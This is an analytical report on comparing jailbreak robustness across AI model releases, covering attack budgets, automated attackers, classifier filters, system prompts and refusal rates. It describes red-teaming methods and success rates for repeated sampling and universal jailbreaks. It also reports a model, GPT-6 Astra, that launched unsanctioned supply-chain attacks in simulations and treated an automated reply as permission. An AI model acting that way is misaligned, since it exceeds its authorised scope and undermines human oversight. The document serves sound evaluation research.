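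The Kaplan–Meier method does not assume a constant chance of success per hour. It tracks the share of searches that have not yet succeeded, and at each success it counts only the testers still working. On the new release, the share drops to 80% at hour 4 and 60% at hour 6, and stays there. The median time is three hours for the old release and over 10 hours for the new one. If one of the unsuccessful testers had stopped at hour 5, only three testers would have been working at hour 6, and the share would have dropped from 80% to 53% (80% × 2/3).

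Both methods work only if the reason testers stop is unrelated to their chance of success. A fixed deadline meets this condition. If testers stop because they have run out of ideas, the hardest searches drop out early and the estimate understates how hard the model is to break.

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (July 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports a real case of unfinished searches. FAR.AI ran 1,500 combinations of publicly documented techniques against each of four models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which FAR.AI reports as a cost "above $14,200".

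Reporting a lower limit is much better than leaving those models out or inventing a number for them. But if each unsuccessful search cost $14,200, that figure is a lower limit only for that search, and the average cost of success could be lower. If the chance of success per dollar is constant and success costs $14,200 on average, 37% of searches would still have found nothing after spending that much. At 95% confidence, the data rule out only an average below about $4,700. That is still about 80 times the figure for Grok 4.5, so the gap between the models remains.

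### Figures from 2026

The institute's later times are for hacking requests rather than biology. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

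The six-hour result is weak evidence that safeguards had stopped improving since Model B, which took seven hours, because the two tests covered different harm categories and possibly different developers' models. The testers were probably also better equipped for the six-hour test, since the UK AI Security Institute had announced an automated technique in February 2026 for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If they were, a similar number of hours would be a sign of progress.

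According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. FAR.AI's search, which included cybersecurity, found none on GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be right, because FAR.AI combined published techniques while the institute's experts could develop new ones, and OpenAI mitigated the specific attacks the institute reported before releasing the model publicly. The institute expected further red teaming to uncover similar attacks.

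## One attempt against 392: matching automated attackers

Automated attackers avoid some of the problems with expert hours. A program can attack two releases in the same week without using what it learned from the first against the second, and it is cheap to rerun. But it can try the same harmful request hundreds of times, and published comparisons sometimes give one side far more tries than the other.

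Chouldechova and colleagues critique a comparison of two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat. That model dates from 2023, so the results reveal little about current releases, but the arithmetic is the same for any model. One method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request. The other, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. The inventors of Generation Exploitation reported success rates of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

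They ran the GCG search for 500 steps, then collected one answer to each request using the final string. For their own method, they sampled eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 answers per request. A scoring model picked the most promising of the 392, and the grader checked only that one. So 0.31 estimates how often a single answer is harmful, while 0.89 roughly estimates how often at least one answer in 392 is. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would also give GCG 392 chances, using the strings from 392 of its 500 steps.

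### How attempts add up

Suppose that each attempt on a request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *K* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If *p* is 0.01, a single attempt nearly always fails, but an attacker with 392 attempts succeeds with probability of about 0.98, because 0.99^392 is about 0.02.

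The same thing can happen between two releases. Suppose each attempt on the old release has a 1% chance of success. If a tester makes 100 attempts per request, the success rate will be about 63%. Each attempt on the new release has a 2% chance, but the tester makes only ten per request, perhaps because the new model costs more to run. The success rate falls to about 18%. The new release looks more than three times as robust, although each attempt on it is twice as likely to work.

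Solving the formula for *p* can correct such a comparison only if *p* is the same for every request, which it seldom is. For Claude Opus 4.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, the single-attempt success rate was 4.7%. If *p* were 4.7% for every request, the success rate would be 38% after ten attempts, close to the measured 33.6%, but 99% after a hundred, when the measured rate was only 63%. Solving for *p* from the 63% gives about 1%, roughly a fifth of the measured single-attempt rate. Presumably some targets in the benchmark fail within a few attempts, while others resist however often the attacker tries. A tester therefore has to measure the success rate at ten attempts directly rather than calculate it from the rate at one or a hundred.

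### Temperature and plain repetition

Repetition helps an attacker only if the model's answers vary. Temperature is the main setting that controls how much they vary. At a temperature of zero, the model picks the most likely next word every time, and at higher temperatures it picks less likely words more often.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the Generation Exploitation experiment with 100 harmful requests, but drew 49 answers to each request under every setting and added two higher temperatures. The attack success rate against the 13B model stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings, apart from the highest temperatures, when they counted each answer separately. It rose with temperature when they counted a request as broken if any of its 49 answers was harmful.

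An extreme case shows how both can be true. Imagine that at a low temperature a model always gives a harmful answer to 20 requests out of 100 and never to the other 80. The single-answer rate is 20%, and asking 49 times changes nothing. At a higher temperature, imagine that it answers every one of the 100 harmfully one time in five. The single-answer rate is still 20%, but 49 tries will break practically all of them. The real shift was milder. As the temperature rose, the chance of success fell for many requests, but other requests went from a chance of practically zero to a small one, and over 49 tries small chances add up. (On the smaller 7B model the single-answer rate rose more noticeably, so a higher temperature can also make individual answers less safe.)

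Testing both releases at temperature zero doesn't entirely remove the problem. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) gave two Claude models 20 harmless prompts, ten times each, at that setting. The exact-match rate between repeated answers was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A tester could therefore get more varied answers from one model than from another at the same temperature.

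An attacker who samples enough varied answers may not need a jailbreak method. Chouldechova and colleagues took the 160 requests from the jailbreak study they had criticised, sent them unmodified to Llama 2 7B Chat, and drew 50 answers to each at a temperature of 2.0. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. In the original study, which used a different grader, the best of the 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others stayed below 60%.

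The 83% overstates the danger, because many of those requests were not really harmful and a temperature of 2.0 is well above what most people use. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. With one answer per request, the success rate was zero according to all three graders. With 100 answers per request, it was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the grader. One of the researchers read the answers informally and put the rate at about 42%. Repetition therefore probably raised the success rate from zero to near 50%, the lowest of the three graders' figures.

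Repetition also explains part of the gap between the graders, because a grader's mistakes add up just as an attacker's successes do. If a grader wrongly labels one in 100 harmless answers as harmful, and its mistakes are independent, there is a 98% chance that it will count at least one of 392 harmless answers as a "success". A grader that is accurate enough for single answers can therefore be useless when an attack counts as successful if any of several hundred answers is labeled harmful.

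Repeating an attack seems to help less on newer models, but it still works on some requests. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 harmful requests, making small random changes to the text on each try. The first try failed on every request for all three models, so a test with one attempt per request would have rated them equal. Within 20 tries, the attack had succeeded on 2% of the requests for Gemini, 7% for GPT-5 and 12% for Claude.

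### Two releases whose curves cross

If extra attempts raised every model's success rate by the same proportion, the choice of budget would matter less, since the ranking would stay the same. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain why it need not. They give each request its own probability of success and assume that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of attempts *N*, the success rate is then approximately

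1 − *C* · *N*^(−α)

where *C* is a constant that depends on α and β. A small α means that many requests have a chance of success very close to zero, so the success rate climbs slowly. After fitting the model to 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues could predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

In an invented example, the old release has α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, and the new release has α = 1 and β = 49.

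| Attempts per request | Success rate, old release | Success rate, new release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 10 | 26% | 17% |
| 23 | 32% | 32% |
| 100 | 41% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 95% |

The old release answers a few requests nearly every time and keeps refusing most of the rest. On the new release, hardly any request is easy to get answered, but a program that keeps asking will eventually get an answer to almost all of them. A developer who tests one attempt per request will report a fivefold improvement, while an outsider who tests 1,000 will report that the new release is almost twice as vulnerable. Both are right, because a casual user and an automated attacker would get different results from these two models. Testers should therefore report the whole curve of success against budget, as Nguyen and colleagues and He and colleagues both recommend. A single point on the curve can't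 show which release is more robust at other budgets.

Researchers have measured crossings like this between attack methods. Feng et al. found that against GPT-4.1-mini, one method started behind another but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. He et al. compared TAP, which uses an AI model to refine its prompts, with random changes to the text. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led 60.5% to 43.5% after five attempts but trailed 91.5% to 96.0% after 100.

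Their figures also imply that which of two models is easier to break can depend on the number of attempts allowed. With up to 100 attempts per request, the random changes broke 96.0% of 200 requests on Llama 3.1 8B and 93.0% on the larger Llama 3.1 70B, so the larger model looks slightly more robust. Yet the attack used more attempts per request on the 8B model, averaging 27.4 against 23.0 with failed requests counted as 100. This could not happen if the 8B model were at least as easy to break at every budget, so the 70B model must have been easier to break at some smaller budget. The final gap is only six requests and could be chance, but a second set of 100 requests shows the same pattern (95% and 88%, with averages of 32.8 and 29.6 attempts). These are two sizes of one model, not successive releases, but the same problem could arise when comparing releases.

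### What to hold equal

Testers can disagree about how many attempts an automated attack makes. One attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested rewrites a request over up to five rounds, in five parallel searches. It draws up to 25 answers from the target, but only the last answer from each search is eligible for the final count, so one tester might count five attempts and another 25. On Vicuna, an older open model, this attack beat a rival attack by 32 percentage points when the rival had a single answer. When Nguyen and colleagues limited both to five answers, it lost by 50 points. They warn that cutting the attack to one search also changed which prompts it explored, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

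He and colleagues propose counting calls to the target, meaning every answer the attacker gets from the model under test, including refusals, blocked answers and any answers collected while the attack warms up. They give three practical reasons. Every attack that works through the normal interface has to call the target. A real attacker is also likely to run short of calls, since developers limit usage and may suspend an account that repeatedly sends harmful requests. Finally, outsiders can count calls even if they don't know the model's size.

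Counting only calls to the target leaves out the attacker's own work. In tests by He and colleagues, one method needed a single call to the target to succeed on 60% of requests against Llama 3.1 8B, but it also needed about 17 calls per request to the attacker's own model. Another needed a budget of 13 calls to the target and only seven to the attacker's model. The researchers therefore record the two counts separately. They acknowledge that neither count includes the length of the answers, the price of the service, or the time people spent writing templates by hand.

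Matching attacks by computing would put all the machine work on one scale, but outsiders don't know how much computing a closed model uses. It would also favor bigger models, because the computing needed for each word grows roughly in line with a model's size. If Mitra had given the Gemma models equal computing on the target's side instead of equal attempts, Gemma 4 would have faced less than a quarter as many attempts as the much smaller Gemma 1. Gemma 4 would probably have looked even more robust than it did, simply because each attempt on it takes more computing.

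Money, the measure FAR.AI used, is closest to what a regulator or a security team wants to know, but it depends on the developer's prices. If a developer halves its prices, the same sum buys twice as many attempts, and the unchanged model becomes cheaper to break. The number of calls to the target is probably the best of these measures for studying the model's own disposition, if the attacker's method and model are held fixed.

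### When a prompt has to work every time

Counting any success makes sense if the attacker needs only one good answer. Someone who wants a dependable prompt, such as one to build into a tool or share with others, needs it to work repeatedly. If a prompt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all of *k* tries succeed is *p*^*k*. For a prompt that works half the time, testers could report either a 99.9% chance of at least one success in ten tries or a 0.1% chance of ten successes.

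Monteuuis and colleagues (May 2026) state in their summary that attack success rates fall by up to 30 percentage points when a prompt must succeed on more than one attempt. Their detailed results show smaller falls, caused by inconsistency in the grader rather than by repeated attempts. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row from the grader instead of one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 points across 11 combinations of attack, target and grader. For one attack, the rate fell from 96% to 80%. The fall disappeared when they set the grader's temperature to zero, so that it always gave the same answer the same verdict.

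So those 12 to 24 points come from randomness in the grader. They don't show that the models would have refused on a second try, which is how most readers would understand the summary. The exact figures are also uncertain, because the paper describes the test set as ten prompts in one place and 1,000 in another.

### An attacker that stays the same while the models improve

Two testers can agree on 100 calls per release and still run very different tests, because many automated attacks use an AI model to write the prompts, and some models are much better at it than others.

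*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. It used 22 open-weight models as attackers, after extra training to stop them refusing to take part. It tested each pair with up to four attack methods on 50 harmful requests, and counted a request as broken if any of up to 25 attempts succeeded. It measured general capability with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

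Attackers' average success rate rose roughly linearly with their score. The highest success rate against a target fell slowly as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's, then quickly once the target's score was higher. The fit was close (R² = 0.83), whereas the UK AI Security Institute found only a weak relationship. One likely reason is that people carried out the institute's attacks, and the models may not have outclassed them as they would a small attacker model.

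Capability may not fully explain the results even in Panfilov and colleagues' data. Their most capable targets were closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which may also have had filters or better safety training. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their capability scores predicted, and the researchers left them out of the fit. Later Llama releases did not keep that advantage, so safety training evidently matters too.

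Still, if the pattern is even roughly right, using the same attacker for several years keeps the tests consistent but distorts the trend in robustness. Each new release is usually more capable than the last, so the attacker falls further behind, and its success rate is likely to drop even if the developer has done nothing new about safety. Real attackers, meanwhile, can switch to better models as they come out.

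Upgrading the attacker between tests creates the opposite error. Suppose an attack has even odds of success when attacker and target are equally capable, and the odds triple with each step the attacker is ahead. (Panfilov and colleagues fit a curve of this general shape, but the numbers here are invented.) The old attacker is as capable as the old release, the new release is one step above both, and the new attacker is one step above the new release.

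| | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacker | 50% | 25% |
| New attacker | 90% | 75% |

A team that keeps its old attacker will report that the success rate has halved. Another team that upgrades its attacker will compare 50% with 75% and report that the new release is worse, although it is harder to break than the old one with either attacker. The second team is right to warn about the higher rate, since the new release will face attackers of the new kind. But the increase reflects changes in both the attacker and the model, and the model became more robust.

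This can happen even when a tester doesn't intend an upgrade. He et al. repeated their tests with a different attacker model of about the same size, replacing Qwen2.5-7B with Mistral-7B. The average success rate of the AutoDAN method rose from 27.7% to 49.0% on one set of requests. On another set, its success rate against GPT-4o fell from 65% to 18%. Some of this may be chance variation between runs, but a tester who had switched attackers between two releases could easily have credited the second release with a 47-point gain that had nothing to do with it. Running both attackers on both releases would have exposed the mistake, but would have required twice as many tests.

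## One model with two sets of filters: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Testers can fairly easily run two attackers on the same release, but outsiders rarely get the same weights with and without their filters. Anthropic came close to offering this in June 2026, when it released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as two configurations of a single model with the same weights. Anyone can use Fable 5, which has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic gives Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, only to a small number of vetted partners, such as those who defend critical software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows that it kept this arrangement in September.

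If an attack works on one of the two products but not the other, the reason must be chance or something outside the weights. Comparing them therefore shows how much factors outside the weights can change a safety result on their own.

### What differs, and who tested which version

Fable 5's new safeguards are classifiers that look for four kinds of topic: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and work on building frontier AI models. The cybersecurity filter has two stages. First, a probe that reads the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The filter then uses both results to determine whether to block the conversation. Anthropic based this design on its earlier "constitutional classifiers". Each model needs its own probe because the probe reads that model's internal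 activity, so even here the filter isn't completely separable from the weights.

The response to a flagged request depends on how the user reaches the model (Anthropic, 2026). In the web, desktop and mobile apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app tells the user. In the Messages API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software, the request fails unless the developer has set up a fallback. The same prompts can therefore produce different results in the app and the API, even though the weights and classifier are the same.

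Anthropic chose which configuration to test according to the purpose of each test.

| Test | Version tested |
|---|---|
| Hacking ability | Mythos 5, safeguards off |
| Resistance of the cyber safeguards to jailbreaks | Fable 5, or Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards |
| Harmful and harmless requests | both |
| Misuse of AI agents | Mythos 5 |
| Running online influence campaigns | a "helpful-only" variant of Mythos 5 |
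| Prompt injection | Mythos 5, with and without product safeguards |

These choices are mostly sensible. Anthropic explains that testing agent misuse on Fable 5 would mix the classifiers' interventions with the model's own response. But a reader looking for Fable 5's safety results has to assemble them from rows about different systems. The helpful-only variant even has different weights, since Anthropic gave it less training to refuse harmful requests. Its results show the model's ability to help an influence campaign rather than its willingness to do so.

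A test run "without safeguards" can still include a system prompt. When Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 would help with malicious coding requests, it kept the standard system prompt of Claude Code, its coding tool.

### How each layer changes a success rate

An input classifier stops an attack before the model answers, so the grader records a failed attack without learning what the model would have done. An output classifier reads the answer as the model produces it, so it may step in after the model has already given some help. In one of Anthropic's hacking tests, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average, in runs that could last up to 300. Counting every flagged run as a failed attack would give a success rate of under 1%, but a grader would have to read the turns before each flag to find out how much help the attacker got.

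Unlike a filter, a system prompt changes what the model itself writes. The attacker sees an ordinary refusal, and an outsider can't tell whether the prompt or the training produced it.

Fallback is the strangest case, since a different model writes the answer. Suppose the classifier flags a share *f* of the attempts. Let *a* be the new model's success rate on the attempts that get through, and *b* the older model's success rate on the flagged ones. The deployed system then has

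ASR = (1 − *f*) · *a* + *f* · *b*

If the developer blocks flagged requests outright, *b* is zero. Suppose the new model would answer 30 of 100 harmful requests, and the classifier flags 80 of the 100, including 28 of those 30. With blocking, two attacks succeed. With fallback to an older model that answers a quarter of the flagged requests, 22 succeed. (If the older model answered half of them, 42 would succeed, more than the 30 with no classifier.) So the same weights and classifier can produce success rates of 30%, 22% or 2%, depending on whether the classifier is on and what happens to flagged requests.

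This affects how to read one of Anthropic's strongest results. The company built an automated attacker that tries to get a model to complete short hacking tasks. It can take up to 400 turns, and when the target blocks it, it can go back and try another approach. With each model's own safeguards on, the attacker completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. The 5% was probably measured with Fable's classifiers blocking requests rather than passing them to Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 had answered those requests, the figure would presumably have been far higher, since Opus 4.8 completes most of these tasks when the attacker asks it directly.

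It is a fair estimate of how often an attacker can use the new weights for these tasks, but a poor estimate of how often an attacker with an Anthropic account can complete them, because that attacker could choose Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic designed the tasks so that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete them.

The extra protection matters more for harder tasks. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 built a complete working exploit in 88.4% of trials on a test using flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. An attacker whom the filter sends back to Opus 4.8 loses most of that ability. A grader who checks only whether the model refused would miss this difference, because help from either model would count as the same success.

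### The model and the product moved in opposite directions

Anthropic sent each of 61 malicious coding requests to the models ten times, without the additional safeguards. Opus 4.8 refused 95.24% of the time and Mythos 5 refused 90.25%, so the new model complied about twice as often. This is evidence against interpreting the drop from 57% to 5% as a sign that the new model refuses hacking requests much more reliably than the old one.

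The two tests use different tasks and different kinds of attack, so one result can't meaningfully be subtracted from the other. But together they make it unlikely that the drop comes from training the model to refuse better. Fable 5 is harder to misuse because Anthropic gave it a stricter filter, even though the model itself is slightly more permissive.

Anthropic also has results for the old weights behind the new filter, which help separate the effects of the weights and the filter. With Gray Swan, it ran a public competition in which people attacked Opus 4.8 behind safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. By early June, participants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work. They found no universal jailbreak and only two jailbreaks for single tasks. The old weights seem very hard to misuse behind the new filter, which again suggests that the filter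 accounts for most of the robustness.

A private competition on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions and produced no jailbreaks. This adds little evidence of robustness, because at the public competition's rate of two successes per 100,000 attempts, the expected number of successes in 2,000 submissions is only 0.04. If the submissions are independent, a result of zero is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 0.15%, which is 75 times the public rate. Unlike Anthropic's automated attacker, participants in both competitions could not rewind a conversation after a block or automate their attacks through the API.

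Other testers got further. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, got Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox flaw despite safeguards like Fable's, and needed five days to adapt its method to the version Anthropic launched. One unnamed partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 with single harmful requests, and none worked. The UK AI Security Institute, which could develop its own attacks, had a jailbreak for single hacking questions within a few hours. About two days later, it had attacks that sometimes worked for several steps of a longer task, but not reliably for a whole one. As with the replayed attacks on Gemma, results from public methods poorly predicted how well a new one would work. The institute added that these times don't measure how Fable 5's safeguards compare with those of other models, because the testing window was short and it had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

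### A system prompt that reverses the ranking

The new classifiers made no visible difference to the results of Anthropic's general test of harmful requests, which covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. Through the API without a system prompt, 96.94% of Fable 5's answers were harmless, compared with 97.09% for Mythos 5, a gap within the margin of error. This is expected, because the classifiers target a few specialised topics.

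The system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app, had a larger effect. It raised Fable 5's share of harmless answers to 98.51%, which cut harmful answers by about half. Through the API, Fable 5 gave harmful answers about a third more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6, an earlier model (3.06% against 2.29%), but on claude.ai it gave them slightly less often (1.49% against 1.71%). Extended thinking is another confound in Anthropic's figures. Those for Sonnet and Opus average over runs with and without it, while Fable 5 always thinks before it answers.

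A test of long conversations about suicide and self-harm shows a much larger effect. Graders judged whether the model responded appropriately throughout each conversation.

| | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (± 9) | 82% (± 8) |
| Opus 4.8 | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
| Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |

The ranking reverses completely depending on whether the tester uses the API or the app. Anthropic's models appear to have been getting worse at these conversations in the API results but better in the app results. The API figures have wide margins of error, so the decline there may be partly chance, but Anthropic's own experts also judged Mythos 5 slightly weaker in this area than its predecessors.

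The weights have not improved, and Anthropic doesn't claim they have. Before the launch, its reviewers found faults, such as the model suggesting substitute behaviours for self-harm that clinicians dispute, and the company rewrote the system prompt to address them. This fix is quick and protects people who use the app, but it doesn't help users of a product built on the API unless the developer adds similar instructions, as Anthropic urges. The score of 96% may be slightly too high, because Anthropic wrote the prompt after seeing the model's mistakes.

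A system prompt doesn't always help. On a similar test of long conversations about child safety, the claude.ai prompt raised Fable 5's score from 88% to 96%, while Sonnet 4.6 scored 92% without a system prompt and 85% with one.

### The same filter on different models

Anthropic's results on prompt injection show that a filter doesn't remove the same share of successful attacks from every model, so testers can't measure that share once and correct for it. The company tested models that browse the web on 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each, and measured how often a model followed a malicious instruction it had seen. It then repeated the test with its existing safeguards, and again with an updated set. All three models below had extended thinking switched on.

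| | No safeguards | Existing safeguards | Updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 6.5% | 0% |

The existing safeguards cut successful attacks by a factor of 63 on Opus 4.8, but by a factor of less than five on Mythos 5 and about three on Mythos Preview. Applying the Opus 4.8 reduction to Mythos 5 would have given a predicted attack success rate of about 0.5%, but the actual rate was 6.5%.

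Someone comparing Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5 could therefore reach any of three conclusions. Without safeguards, the models are about equally vulnerable. With the existing safeguards, the newer model is 13 times worse. With the updated safeguards, the attacks almost never work on either model. All three conclusions are correct, but the first describes the weights alone, and customers could use only the systems described by the other two.

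It is unclear why the existing safeguards protected Opus 4.8 so much better. They may have suited the particular attacks that worked on that model, in which case protection could drop similarly whenever a developer puts a new model behind an old filter. Anthropic noticed the problem only because it tested the new model and the existing safeguards together. Testing the filter on an old model and the new model on its own would not have revealed it.

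The zeros in the last column also deserve some caution. Anthropic developed the updated safeguards in response to this test's results, and if it used the same attacks to guide the work, new attacks may succeed more often. The test also can no longer rank the models once nearly every attack fails.

How much a filter helps also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. In a separate test on coding agents, safeguards reduced the share of successful attempts on Sonnet 4.6 without thinking from 45.26% to 8.70%. But with 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker succeeded at least once in every one of the 40 scenarios, with or without safeguards.

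### The cost to harmless requests

A developer can always lower the attack success rate by blocking more requests, so a filter should also be judged by how much harmless use it blocks. This is usually measured as over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. Fable 5's filters do not appear to increase it. Through the API, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of sensitive but harmless requests, compared with 0.03% for Mythos 5. The system prompt had a larger effect, raising the rate to 0.49% on claude.ai, which is still only about one request in 200.

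However, Anthropic ran Fable 5 with its model-switching mechanism on. If a classifier wrongly flags a harmless question and Opus 4.8 answers it, the over-refusal rate does not rise, even though the user did not get the model they asked for. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi complains that a "(sometimes comically) broad range of biological questions" triggers this downgrade. Anthropic acknowledges that it prioritized robustness and coverage to launch sooner, and promises to make the classifiers more precise.

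Security professionals face the same drawback. Mythos 5 helped with 99.64% of security coding requests that were legitimate or dual-use (useful for attack or defence), against 94.84% for Opus 4.8. But Fable 5's filter deliberately covers dual-use work, for which Anthropic recommends Opus 4.8, so mainly the partners who have Mythos 5 benefit from the model's greater helpfulness in this field. A better measure of how much the filter hinders legitimate users would also include the share of harmless requests that end up with the older model.

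### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with the classifiers off

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took the opposite approach with OpenAI's models and removed the filter to see what the model would do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes its pre-release tests. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so no real system was at risk. Testers gave Astra a cybersecurity exercise and, without trying to jailbreak it, recorded whether it attacked targets outside the exercise. OpenAI treats such attacks as a separate danger from malicious users, though the same classifiers are supposed to block both.

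GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people's systems rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). If each model had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both nonzero percentages is 48, with 14 completed attacks by Astra and three by Sol. Even with so few runs, the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance, but the true ratio of Astra's rate to Sol's could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 15.

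The comparison isolates the models themselves only if Sol also ran without its classifiers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that it turned off Astra's because they would have hidden what the model attempts, but this explanation covers only Astra. Sol very probably ran the same way. In July, AISI had already tested Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled, and CyberScoop quotes the institute as saying this was standard in its cyber testing. If Sol's classifiers had been on, they might have stopped some attacks, and 6.3% would understate what the model does by itself.

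The models' own behaviour also changed the test conditions. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so they never got the reply. A human supervisor who answered "no" might have lowered Astra's attack rate without any change to the model or the filters. The lack of a refusal can't explain everything, though, because Astra had already decided to propose the attack. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated outside target.

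OpenAI's own test without production safeguards, in which Sol attacked the infrastructure around a hard hacking exercise more than half the time and Astra never did, had ranked the two models the other way round. OpenAI concluded from its alignment tests that Astra is better than Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". Both results can be accurate. OpenAI's simulation reproduced one particular temptation, and its training may have taught Astra to resist that one without making it more cautious elsewhere. AISI's scenarios were also based on earlier incidents, but they offered the model different targets and different ways to reach them. (Astra may also have noticed that the environment was simulated, which AISI considers the main limitation of its results.)

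So even with the filters off, which of the two models looks safer depends on the situation.

### Whether to judge the product or the model

One argument for judging the model and its filters together is that nearly everyone uses them together. CyberScoop quotes the institute as saying that the conditions in its July tests, open internet access and disabled classifiers, "do not reflect how frontier models are made available to the public". News coverage tends to omit this qualification. In December, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards. According to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, from the Turkish broadcaster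 TRT Haber, OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter protections.

Judging the model without its filters can also penalise a developer for reasonably splitting safety work between them. A developer with a good classifier doesn't need the model to refuse every suspicious-looking request, and may prefer it to be helpful. Mythos 5's lower refusal rate on malicious coding requests would then be a design choice, and evaluators would need to check whether the filter catches what the model lets through. Filters are also much quicker to fix than weights, as Anthropic's updated browser safeguards show.

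However, Mythos 5's partners use the model without the extra filters, and anyone who stole the weights might too. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state attacker who made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of getting at the model's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. Classifiers also cover only the subjects their designers chose. For other subjects, and for any attack that gets past the classifiers, the model's own tendencies are the remaining protection.

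This argument is strongest for unsanctioned actions by the model itself. A person trying to misuse Fable 5 has to get through a filter without seeing how it works, while a capable agent may be able to work around its containment from the inside. AISI warns that sandboxing and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. That makes the 29.2% worrying even if OpenAI's classifiers would have blocked all of those attacks.

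Results for deployed systems also go out of date faster. Anthropic updates system prompts and classifiers on a different schedule from its models, and describes its Fable 5 results as a snapshot from early June 2026. A customer reading them in August may have been using the same weights with different filters under the same product name.

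## When the refusal policy changes: OpenAI's move to safe completions

A developer can also change what it counts as a good answer to a risky request. A test written under the old rules may then give misleading results for the new model, even if the comparison accounts for weights, filters and attacks. OpenAI made such a change with GPT-5 in August 2025. It had trained earlier models, including GPT-5's predecessor o3, to either answer a request fully or refuse it. It trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that stays within its safety rules, which it calls a "safe completion".

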